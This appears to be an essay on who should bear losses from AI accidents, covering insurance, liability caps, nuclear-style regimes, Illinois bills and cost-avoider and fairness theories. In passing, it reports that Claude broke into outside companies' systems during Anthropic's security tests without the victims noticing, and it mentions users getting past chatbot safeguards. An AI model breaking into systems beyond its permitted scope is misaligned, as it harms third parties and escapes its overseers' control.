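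Developers' own insurance is small compared with the losses they could cause. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported in 2025 that some people who knew OpenAI's policy put its limit for new kinds of AI risk at $300 million, though another person said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 0.3 percent of a $100 billion loss. Semafor compared that amount with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors by then.

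That limit matters to business customers because the developer has promised to indemnify them. If one fault in the training data led to a $2 million copyright judgment against each of 1,000 customers, the developer would owe $2 billion, nearly seven times the $300 million. The promise has no cap, but customers can collect only what the developer is able to pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting aside investors' money for claims, according to press reports from October 2025. OpenAI also discussed creating a captive, an insurer it would own. Anthropic has since advertised for a head of insurance to build the function "from the ground up".

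Setting money aside makes the developer's owners bear more of the loss, as Shavell recommends. It helps customers and injured people only if the developer can't spend the money on something else and its other creditors can't take it. A $5 billion account that the developer could empty to buy computer chips would offer very little protection. The account also wouldn't pay a business customer's own claims unless the developer had promised to cover them.

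### Compulsory insurance and industry pools

Governments could require developers to buy liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. Injured people would then have an insurer to collect from. Insurers that inspected developers' precautions could also charge careless companies more.

The mandate would have to be very large to change behaviour in the $100 billion example. The developer with $10 billion in assets would need another $30 billion of insurance before the $200 million safety programme paid for itself. At that point the programme would cut the insurer's expected payments by $150 million a year and the developer's expected loss by $50 million. The mandate works only if the insurer can see that the developer runs the programme and lowers the premium in return. If it can't, insurance may make the developer less careful, because somebody else now pays for most of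 its mistakes.

Nobody sells $30 billion of AI liability cover, so requiring developers to buy it would amount to banning their models. A smaller requirement might still drive out universities and start-ups while barely affecting the richest companies. A legislature could scale the requirement to how dangerous a model is, but someone would have to measure the danger. A mandate would also be hard to enforce against people who download open weights.

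An industry pool would avoid some of these limits. If one developer caused a disaster and four others had each promised to pay $5 billion, the pool would add $20 billion. Each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals, because it would pay for their carelessness. American nuclear operators already inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

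Careful developers could reasonably object to paying for careless ones through a shared pool. Rivals might also use inspections to learn one another's secrets or keep newcomers out. An AI disaster might make customers leave every developer at once, so the pool would need money when its members had the least.

Governments can share the risk too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring them to offer cover and committing the government to pay part of very large losses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for AI disasters and charging developers fees based on their risk. The fees would encourage developers to be careful, but officials would have to estimate the risk with even less data than insurers have for ordinary claims.

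### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, courts would award punitive damages that include a share of the risk the developer could never pay for after a catastrophe. Weil also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability for dangerous AI activities.

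In the running example, the developer leaves others to bear $900 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the same weakness in its model also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $50 million in damage. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by 10 percent of $9 billion, or $900 million a year, which equals the expected harm it leaves to others. The developer could barely afford the award. If the $200 million safety programme halved the chance of both kinds of accident, it would then save the developer about $500 million a year.

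Weil's approach is an elegant solution if courts can estimate the numbers, including the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A jury that put that probability at 10 percent instead of 1 percent would award $90 billion for the same accident. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the approach needs a change in the law.

The US constitution may also limit the awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and a $9 billion award would be 180 times the $50 million in compensation. In 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. But in 1993 it considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil's idea some support.

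Weil's proposal could also discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins that Claude had committed during tests, and neither of the first two victims it reached had noticed the break-in. A developer that expected to face a $9 billion award might search less thoroughly or wait for the victim to find out. Courts could reduce the award against developers that reported an accident promptly.

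The method depends on smaller accidents that come from the same weakness as the disaster. A developer might cheaply prevent the visible accidents and leave the larger danger unchanged. If the first serious accident were the disaster, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages.

### Nuclear liability law

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers wouldn't fully cover a reactor accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what they could owe. The Act now requires operators to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large commercial reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion, and compensation beyond that depends on Congress.

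The law also makes it easier for victims to recover compensation. After a serious enough accident, nuclear operators give up many defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The operator's insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether a faulty valve or the person who installed it caused the accident. International nuclear treaties go further and allow claims only against the operator.

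Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) for similar treatment of the worst AI accidents. Developers would have strict, exclusive but limited liability, and would have to insure it. Victims could claim only from the developer, and not from a software firm that had built on the model. The commercial contracts usually do the opposite, leaving most of the injury risk with the business customer. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and press for better safety rules, since they would be paying for failures.

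The cap is the hardest part to defend. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, a $16 billion limit would leave victims or taxpayers to cover the other $84 billion, and the operator would have less reason to prevent accidents. Supporters can reply that a guaranteed $16 billion is worth more than an unlimited promise from a bankrupt company. Japan placed no cap on its nuclear operators' liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the government had to take control of the operator and finance its compensation payments, which have exceeded 10 trillion yen.

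This kind of law is also easier to apply to reactors than to AI models. A reactor has a licence, an address and one operator, while a model may run on thousands of computers in many countries, some of them controlled by people who removed its safeguards. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer still counts as the operator of a copy it can't reach. Insurers also have better evidence about reactors, including the Three Mile Island accident, for which they paid about $71 million.

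### Liability shields

Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers of the most expensive AI models from liability for "critical harms", which are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. They include attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons that the model helped someone make, and conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published its safety and transparency reports.

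OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that this approach focuses on the most serious dangers while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. It also wanted to avoid conflicting state rules and move towards a national standard. Supporters of such shields can also argue that a developer that followed the rules shouldn't go bankrupt because a terrorist misused its model, and that after a disaster, juries may find any precaution inadequate.

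These arguments are strongest if the rules are demanding and somebody checks that developers follow them. A published safety report doesn't show that the developer did what the report describes. The shield would also protect a developer that was careless but not reckless, and negligence law is meant to prevent carelessness.

The threshold would also produce odd results. A careless developer could owe the full cost of an accident that caused $900 million in property damage, but nothing for one that caused $1.1 billion. The developer's business customers wouldn't be protected, so victims might sue the software firm or hospital that used the model.

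The table shows how the same $100 billion loss would be divided under each arrangement. It assumes that the developer has $10 billion and is liable unless the shield applies. In the nuclear row, a reactor owner takes the developer's place.

| Who bears a $100 billion loss, in billions of dollars | Developer | Insurers and other companies in the industry | Victims or taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, no insurance | 10 | 0 | 90 |
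| Compulsory insurance of $30 billion | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Pool with $5 billion from each of four rivals | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| US nuclear limits | 0.2 | 15.8 | 84 |
| SB 3444, if the developer qualifies | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last row leaves out anything victims might recover from the developer's business customers. Nuclear law also protects the company from very large claims but provides a fund in exchange. SB 3444 would give victims no guaranteed payment.

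The AI law Illinois adopted in 2026 came from a different bill, SB 315. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July and that large AI companies must now write plans for reducing risk. They must also arrange yearly independent audits of their safety practices. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) describes this requirement as applying to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. Insurers could use such audits to set premiums. A legislature that wanted to shield developers could require them to pass an audit first and to keep a fixed sum available for victims.

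## When is moving risk efficient?

Developers often justify moving risk to customers by arguing that customers can prevent some harms more easily. Economists call such a move efficient if it lowers the total cost of accidents, no matter who pays. An efficient transfer can still be unfair, because a low total may include a ruinous loss for one person.

### The efficiency argument

The argument starts from Shavell's sum of harm and precautions. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets the same goal of minimizing the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. It counts the loss of a leg as a cost, even though pricing it would seem callous. Under this goal, some accidents aren't worth preventing because the precautions would cost more than the harm.

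To minimize the total cost of losses and precautions, a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. A party that bears the whole loss has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than it saves, and no others. The cheapest cost avoider is sometimes the customer or the user. Drivers, for example, can avoid driving drunk more easily than a carmaker can stop them. If the customer of an AI product can likewise avoid a loss more cheaply than the developer, a contract that moves the loss from the developer to the customer lowers the total cost.

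The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison of costs as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of precautions (*B*). Skipping a precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

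Hand didn't put numbers on any of the formula's three terms. He thought it fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours in daylight, but added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". In this case, the formula's most famous use, he was judging the owner of the sunken barge, who was the victim. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, and two companies responsible for the careless mooring bore a third each.

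A court that uses Hand's formula has to estimate the burden of precautions, the probability of harm, and the size of the loss. Under Calabresi's approach, the court only has to decide who was best placed to compare these, and it leaves the comparison to that party. Calabresi and Hirschoff compared the two approaches and preferred the second.

### A 500-dollar safeguard

Suppose the developer in the clinic case can spend 500 dollars a year on extra tests of the model's dose calculations, which would halve the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a 2 million dollar injury. *B* is then 500 dollars and *PL*, the expected harm that the tests prevent, is 1,000 dollars, so the developer should pay for them.

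If the contract caps the developer's liability at 60,000 dollars, the developer won't run the tests. They cost 500 dollars and would only reduce its expected liability from 60 dollars a year to 30. The software firm would save 970 dollars, but it can't change the model. The cap would have to exceed 1 million dollars, about 17 times the yearly fee, for the tests to save the developer more than they cost.

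The developer's defenders can reply with an example from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). A rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, and adding a third animal to the herd would destroy another 3 dollars of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays 3 dollars in damages for the third animal. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. The third animal costs him 3 dollars either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle under both rules.

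The software firm could likewise pay the developer to run the tests. The developer would lose 470 dollars a year by running them, and the firm would gain 970, so any yearly payment between those figures would leave both better off. On this view, the cap changes who pays for safety but not the amount of safety.

Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. However, Medema (2020) writes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase didn't consider it his article's central insight and used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction. Coase wrote that in real life, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The cost of doing this can be high enough to prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

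### What the bargain requires

The software firm has to know the risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that knowing the average risk isn't enough. Suppose diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that pays for better hygiene can't charge more for its meals, because diners can't tell it from a dirtier one, so all the kitchens stay dirty. Shavell concluded that courts in this situation shouldn't let sellers argue that customers had accepted the risk.

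That conclusion weakens a common defence of AI disclaimers. Customers who read that a model can make mistakes learn about the average risk, but not whether this developer tested its dose calculations. The firm could ask for the test results or insist on a guarantee, either of which would give the developer a reason to run the tests. But the standard contracts mostly exclude guarantees of accuracy.

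The bargain must also be cheap to make. The tests create a net gain of only 500 dollars a year, so if each side pays a lawyer 300 dollars, the fees exceed the first year's gain. Standard terms avoid this expense by ruling out negotiation, but that also prevents the parties from bargaining over the tests.

Bargaining costs are a bigger obstacle when one safeguard protects many customers. Suppose 100 firms like this one use the model, and a 50,000 dollar safeguard would halve the risk for all of them. The firms would save 97,000 dollars a year in total, and the developer would save 3,000. But each firm would prefer to let the others pay, and even if the developer contributes its 3,000 dollars, at least 49 firms must contribute the full 970 dollars they would each save. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such "freeloaders" as a cost of bargaining.

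Finally, the parties who are bargaining have to bear the losses. If the patient can't recover from anyone, halving her risk saves neither company any money. The tests would still be worth 1,000 dollars a year to patients, but split among 5,000 patients that is 20 cents each, too little for any of them to negotiate with a software company. A firm too poor to pay for the injury has a similarly weak reason to prevent it. Bargaining between companies can therefore produce the right precautions only if the law first makes one of them responsible for the patient's loss.

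### A formal model of the bargain

The developer could avoid collecting contributions by building the safeguard first and raising its fees afterwards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this sequence for one developer that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer chooses how much safety training to pay for, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the basic version of the analysis, only the firms lose money from accidents.

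The developer still invests, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it negotiates fees after spending the money, so it gets only part of the gain, depending on its bargaining power. If it could capture 40 percent of the 100 firms' savings, it would collect 38,800 dollars in extra fees and save 3,000 dollars in liability. It would lose 8,200 dollars a year on a 50,000 dollar safeguard that is worth 100,000 dollars to it and the firms combined. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms would pay more as a group, but they don't pay that much when each negotiates separately.

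Tsoy then makes the developer liable too. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees, and both safety spending and profits stay the same. This result, which resembles Coase's, suggests that a liability cap between two well-informed companies may harm safety less than the 30 dollar figure implies. It also means that removing the cap wouldn't fix the underinvestment.

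When companies become liable for harm they previously left to others, they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety if the spending can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly reduces their profits, and they may spend less. Whether the companies have to pay at all therefore matters more to the clinic's patients than how the companies divide the cost.

The result that dividing existing liability changes nothing depends on the companies knowing the accident costs and being able to bargain over their precautions as well as the fees. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and the paper's main measure of welfare excludes direct harm to consumers. The model is better evidence about contracts between companies than about consumer chatbot terms.

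### When several parties can take care

Choosing a single cheapest cost avoider can leave useful precautions untaken. Suppose the clinics can also reduce the risk by having a nurse check unusual doses, which costs 200 dollars a year and cuts the chance of injury by 40 percent. For simplicity, this example leaves out the software firm, and the clinics pay any injured patient unless the developer has to.

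| Yearly cost in dollars | Precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes care | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Developer runs the tests | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Nurses check | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Both | 700 | 600 | 1,300 |

The clinics are the cheapest cost avoider, because the nurses' checks alone lower the total more than the tests alone. But if the clinics bear every loss, the developer has no reason to run the tests and the total stays at 1,400 dollars. If the developer always pays, the clinics have no reason to check and the total is 1,500 dollars. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party that could reduce a harm will invest too little in doing so if it has no exposure. It adds that current law exposes the person who approves an agent's final step, but not the designer of the memory or search component that caused the error.

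Negligence law can produce both precautions. If the developer has to pay only when it skipped the tests, it will spend 500 dollars on them to avoid an expected bill of 1,200 dollars. The clinics then bear the remaining losses, so they will spend 200 dollars on checks to save 400. Strict liability also works if the developer can refuse to pay when the nurses didn't check. Under either rule, the court has to know which precautions were worth taking.

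Splitting the loss in half would work less well. With the nurses checking, the tests would prevent 600 dollars in losses but save the developer only 300, so it still wouldn't spend 500 on them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites an argument that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. That is a good reason to make both liable, but their shares should depend on what each did.

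A 2026 Colorado law described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) adopts shares of this kind for discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. Courts divide fault between developers and the organisations that use their systems. But jurors may not assess shares of fault as precisely as the theory requires. The same paper cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50 percent in states where doing so bars the victim from recovering anything than in states without such a cut-off.

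Clinics pay wages for nurses' checks, but the checks may also delay care, because a nurse who is checking one dose can't see the next patient. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) combines liability sharing with a mathematical model of queues for this reason. Greater liability for the clinic could make each consultation safer but leave more people waiting for one.

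### How much people use the model

Even with both precautions, 600 dollars of expected harm remains each year. Suppose negligence law protects the clinics too, so patients bear this loss. If the clinics ask the assistant 6,000 questions a year, each question carries 10 cents of expected harm that the fee doesn't include. A clinic will ask a question worth only 4 cents more than the fee, and the patients lose more than the clinic gains.

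Shavell made this argument about taxis in 1980. If careful drivers don't pay for the accidents that still happen, fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents and some people walk instead. But pedestrians who are always compensated may walk too much in dangerous places. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both drivers and pedestrians the right incentive about how much to drive or walk, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. A tax on driving combined with negligence law could give both the right incentive.

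Efficiency also depends on how the developer charges. Shavell observed that the owner of a power mower who can claim for any injury has no reason to mow less often. A flat chatbot subscription is similar, since the user pays nothing extra for another question. A charge per token can include a small amount for accidents. But in Tsoy's model the developer invests more in safety under subscriptions, because charges per token raise the firms' cost of serving each customer and reduce what the developer can collect. Which pricing is better depends on whether overuse or underinvestment in safety is the larger problem.

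American courts generally limit strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would protect the developers of popular chatbots from strict liability because so many people use them, even though heavy use also means more accidents.

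*Governing AI Agents* warns that a higher standard of care for specialised agents could deter companies such as OpenAI and Google from building them. If patients then use a general chatbot that makes more errors than a specialised medical agent would have, the stricter standard could increase total harm.

### Four faults

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, assigns more duties to the party that controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, profits from the system or has the skill to act. For accuracy, this means the developer trains a reliable model and discloses its limits, the firm that builds a product with the model tests it for that use, and the organisation using the product watches for errors.

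Teichmann writes about regulatory duties rather than damages, but control, foreseeability and capability are also good clues to who can prevent harm cheaply. Benefit is a weaker clue, because a company can profit from a product without being able to make it safer. Benefit has more to do with how much of the product the company sells.

The criteria can also conflict. A developer that publishes its model's weights may still know best how to fix the model, but it no longer controls the copies. Teichmann treats this loss of control as a reason for lighter duties. That makes sense for repairs after publication, but not for tests beforehand, when the developer still had full control. Otherwise a developer could reduce its duties by giving up control.

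The cheapest cost avoider for a false answer depends on how easily the user can check it. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a court case, one in 50 of the cases it gives is invented, and citing an invented case costs her 2,000 dollars on average. Looking up the case takes a minute, or 4 dollars of her time, and prevents 40 dollars of expected loss, so she should check. In Jake Moffatt's case, by contrast, Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot once instead of leaving every customer to check its answers.

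A **misconfigured agent** is more often the customer's responsibility. If a clinic lets an agent delete appointments when it only needs to read them, the clinic can fix the setting in ten minutes. But if the developer made deletion the default, 10,000 customers would spend a total of about 1,700 hours changing it, whereas the developer could change it for all of them at once. In Anthropic's security tests, either Anthropic or its contractor Irregular could have checked the internet connection, but the companies that Claude broke into could not.

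When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, he can prevent the harm most easily, by stopping, so the law should hold him liable first. That does little good if nobody can identify him, and the developer may then be the only one left who can prevent the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that a user who got around the safeguards broke the chain of causation. To succeed, a developer would have to prove who the user was and that he bypassed the safeguards, and possibly also that the safeguards were good enough.

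Whether safeguards are good enough depends partly on their cost to innocent users. Coase described harm as reciprocal, since protecting one person means restricting another. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent $1 million of harm a year but refuse 200,000 harmless requests. The filter is worth having if each refusal costs a user $3, for a total of $600,000, but not if each costs $6, for a total of $1.2 million.

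The case for moving risk to customers is weakest for a hidden model defect. If a model confuses two units of insulin, the developer might find the fault with one $20,000 test. A hundred customers each running the same test would spend $2 million, and they would know less about where to look. The developer may already have evidence of the fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares a developer that ignores warning signs in its own records with a tugboat operator that failed to obtain the means of learning about a danger, and considers the developer's legal position arguably weaker because it already had the information.

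### When the cheapest cost avoider is unknown

When a court can't tell whether an agent deleted a clinic's records because of the clinic's settings, the firm's software or the model, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most cheaply correct a mistake in assigning it, by paying whoever can best prevent the harm to take care. The software firm already has contracts with the developer and its clinics. If nurses' checks turn out to be the best precaution, the firm can offer a discount to clinics that make them. A patient can't arrange any of this, so uncertainty about the cause is a reason to make one of the companies pay her first and let them settle who finally bears the cost.

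Logs of the agent's actions would often settle the question, but the companies decide what to record. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence isn't neutral when the developer or the organisation using the agent controlled the logging. If courts left the loss with the victim whenever logs were missing, companies would have a reason to keep fewer.

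## When is moving risk fair to the people who receive it?

An efficient arrangement may leave an injured patient to bear her whole loss. Whether that is fair to her depends on what she agreed to, what risks she imposes on others, who profits from the assistant, and whether she could reasonably object. Philosophers and legal theorists have based a principle of fairness on each of these considerations.

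### Consent

The simplest defence of moving a risk to someone is that they accepted it. Adults may take risks for things they want, and a climber who breaks her leg on a mountain she chose has nobody to blame. When someone else created the risk, the defence works only if the person who accepted it knew roughly what they were accepting and could have refused without losing much.

The software firm in the clinic case comes close to meeting both conditions. Its lawyer can read the 60,000 dollar cap, and the firm can compare developers and charge clinics more to cover the risk. But it can't easily find out how well this developer tested its dose calculations.

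Consent justifies a disclaimer for familiar errors much better than it justifies a term that would surprise the subscriber. Most people click "accept" without reading, so it is hard to say what they have agreed to. A subscriber who does this probably knows that chatbots make mistakes and may decide to trust one with a recipe anyway. She has then accepted the risk of a spoiled dinner, but not an unlimited indemnity that she had no reason to expect.

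Reading the terms doesn't help someone who can't refuse them. Suppose the clinic requires its nurses to use the assistant and approve each dose it suggests. A nurse who objects has to find another job. If other clinics are hiring and this one pays extra for the responsibility, she has arguably accepted the risk in exchange for the extra pay. But if every clinic in the region uses a similar tool, she can't avoid the risk by changing clinics, so her agreement shows little more than her need for a salary.

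Keating (1997) argues in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* that private contracts can't by themselves settle the terms on which people may endanger one another. Safety matters too much to a person's life to depend on bargaining strength, so terms are fair only if both sides could accept the reasons for them. He still gives people's choices some weight, which seems right because a rule that ignored them would stop people from choosing well-paid dangerous work.

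Nobody asks the patient or other outsiders for consent. But a rule that required everyone's actual consent would forbid nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that any resident could then stop anyone else from driving in her town. It is also unclear when a risk is too small to need consent. The philosopher Robert Nozick noticed that in his own tradition, even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to set a probability of harm below which endangering him does not violate them.

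Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they would know their odds and choose the arrangement with the highest expected well-being. Both approaches would probably favour compensating the injured patient, since she can't spread her loss as a developer can. They could lead to different conclusions about a safeguard that cost everyone a good deal and saved very few people. According to the encyclopedia, the exercise probably doesn't help much with actual risks, because uncertainty about an accident is very different from not knowing who you are.

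### Reciprocity

Drivers endanger other drivers without asking, and few people think this is unfair. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) explains that people have to put up with risks they impose on one another roughly equally. They can claim compensation when an injury comes from a risk that is greater than the risks they impose in return, and different in kind.

Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so a pilot has to pay for a collision only if he flew carelessly. People in the houses below pose no danger to planes, so the pilot has to pay for damage on the ground even if he flew carefully. Fletcher explains the law on animals in the same way. Most households have pets, children or friends who pose some risk to the neighbours, but hardly anyone keeps a wild animal, so its keeper has to pay for any harm it does.

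In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and did $500 in damage. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owner pay. In Fletcher's account, the ship endangered the dock far more than the dock endangered the ship. If two ships had sheltered at the same buoy and scraped each other, neither owner would have owed the other anything.

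A test that only weighed costs and benefits, as Hand's formula does, would have left the dock owner with the loss. Fletcher thought such a test protects individuals too little, because victims must bear the harm from any risk that benefits the community. He proposed instead that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Society may still need some people to face more than their share of danger. Those people can't forbid the activity, but they can claim compensation if it hurts them.

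The patient who gets a wrong dose is like the people under the flight path. She does nothing that endangers the developer, so on this principle she should recover damages from the developer even if its tests were thorough. Two travel firms that use agents to book with each other are more like two planes, since each firm's agent can botch the other's bookings. A hotel owner who still answers her own email, and loses a weekend's trade because an agent cancelled the wrong rooms, is in the same position as the patient.

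Fletcher allows excuses for people who acted under compulsion or couldn't have known of the danger. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young. The court refused compensation because nobody would have anticipated this. A developer could make the same excuse for a fault that no known test would have found. The excuse would be less convincing for wrong answers in general, since developers themselves warn the public about them. Even when an excuse succeeds, Fletcher thinks the victim keeps her right to compensation and might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

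Reciprocity works better between strangers than between companies and their customers. According to Keating, writers in this tradition have generally thought that strict liability should give way when the parties have a contract. Fletcher used reciprocity to justify only one rule on manufacturers' liability, which lets bystanders claim for injuries from a product.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the principle even for strangers. He finds no convincing moral reason behind it and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Suppose a shop's agent sends a stranger a $3,000 invoice for a sofa she never ordered, and she pays without looking at it. She posed no risk to the shop, so reciprocity would make the shop bear her whole loss, including any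 fees she paid to borrow the money. But she could have avoided the loss by reading one line. The patient who got the wrong dose had no such way to avoid the harm, so avoidability strengthens her claim.

### Benefit

Two careful drivers may impose the same risk on each other, but after a crash only one may be in a wheelchair. Fletcher argues that the injured driver should bear the loss, because making the other driver pay would merely replace a risk of injury with a risk of liability. Keating accepts this reasoning when the law can only move a loss from one individual to another, but he argues that it fails when a large enterprise can spread the loss among everyone who gains from its activity.

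His main example is a 1968 decision about a drunken sailor. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn for repairs. A seaman named Lane came back from shore leave after midnight and, for no reason anyone could discover, turned some wheels that controlled the water in the dock's tanks. The dock flooded, and the ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. The dock's owner sued the government as Lane's employer.

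Efficiency arguably favoured the government, because the dock's owner could have fitted locks to the valves, as most modern docks had. Judge Henry Friendly made the government pay anyway. He held that an enterprise can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and sailors returning drunk is a characteristic risk of running ships. If Lane had set fire to the bar instead, the government wouldn't have owed anything, because any customer might do that.

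Wrong answers are a typical risk of chatbots. So are users' attempts to get past their safeguards, which suggests that xAI should bear some of the cost of the images Grok produced, even if users asked for them. But if a man uses a chatbot to write a polite letter to his landlord and then burns the building down, the fire is unrelated to any risk particular to chatbots.

Users profit from AI too, and Keating's principle already allows for this, since he quotes a New Jersey court that included "the buyers who profit from its use" among those who should share the cost. The way to make users share it is through the price. Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers and each year one in 10,000 of them loses 10,000 dollars through the model's errors. The 1,000 victims lose 10 million dollars in total, which a charge of 1 dollar a year per subscriber would cover, apart from the cost of handling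 claims. Under the standard terms, a victim who pays 20 dollars a month bears nearly all of her loss, although she benefited no more from the service than subscribers who lost nothing. Because all subscribers benefit, it is fairer to charge each of them the dollar than to leave the losses with the victims.

The reply is stronger for business customers. Suppose the software firm makes a profit of 140,000 dollars a year from the clinic assistant and the developer makes 20,000 from the firm's fees. If they shared the 2,000 dollars of expected loss in proportion to profit, the firm would bear 1,750 dollars and the developer 250. Under the 60,000 dollar cap, the firm bears 1,940 dollars and the developer 60. By this standard the cap is somewhat too low, but not outrageous.

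The principle also depends on whether anyone can spread the loss. Keating contrasts a modern bottling company, which fills so many bottles that some are sure to burst, with a man in a nineteenth-century case who raised a stick to separate two fighting dogs and hit a bystander in the eye. The company can estimate its accidents and include them in its prices, but making the man pay would only have moved a ruinous loss from the bystander to him. Liability insurance can make the man's position more like the company's. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model for free has no customers to charge and probably no insurance, so the argument for making him pay is weak. Even a large developer would struggle to spread the cost of a failure that hit every user on the same day.

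### Whether anyone could reasonably object

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an act is wrong depends on whether anybody could reasonably reject a set of rules that permits it. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so small gains to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between killing a man called Bob and letting ten million people feel slight discomfort. Killing Bob would be wrong however many people it spared, because his loss would be far greater than any one of theirs.

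Contractualists disagree about how this applies to risks. Some judge a rule by each person's prospects beforehand, so the patient can object only to a tiny chance of a wrong dose. Others consider the injury that somebody will almost certainly suffer, and let that person object to the full injury, not just the chance of it.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main thought experiment before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there are three to choose from:

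- The crippling vaccine saves every child, but the virus leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.
- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name.

If a healthy life for one child, Ann, scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the crippling vaccine gives her 8 and the risky vaccine gives her an expected score of 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Frick concludes that this choice is justifiable to all of them, including the thousand or so who will die. The selective vaccine isn't justifiable to all of them, because the children it is sure to fail gain nothing from it.

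Scanlon originally judged such choices by their outcomes. The risky vaccine will almost certainly kill some child, and on his original view her objection to dying is stronger than any child's objection to a paralysed leg, so the crippling vaccine is the right choice. Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his mind and credited an early version of Frick's article.

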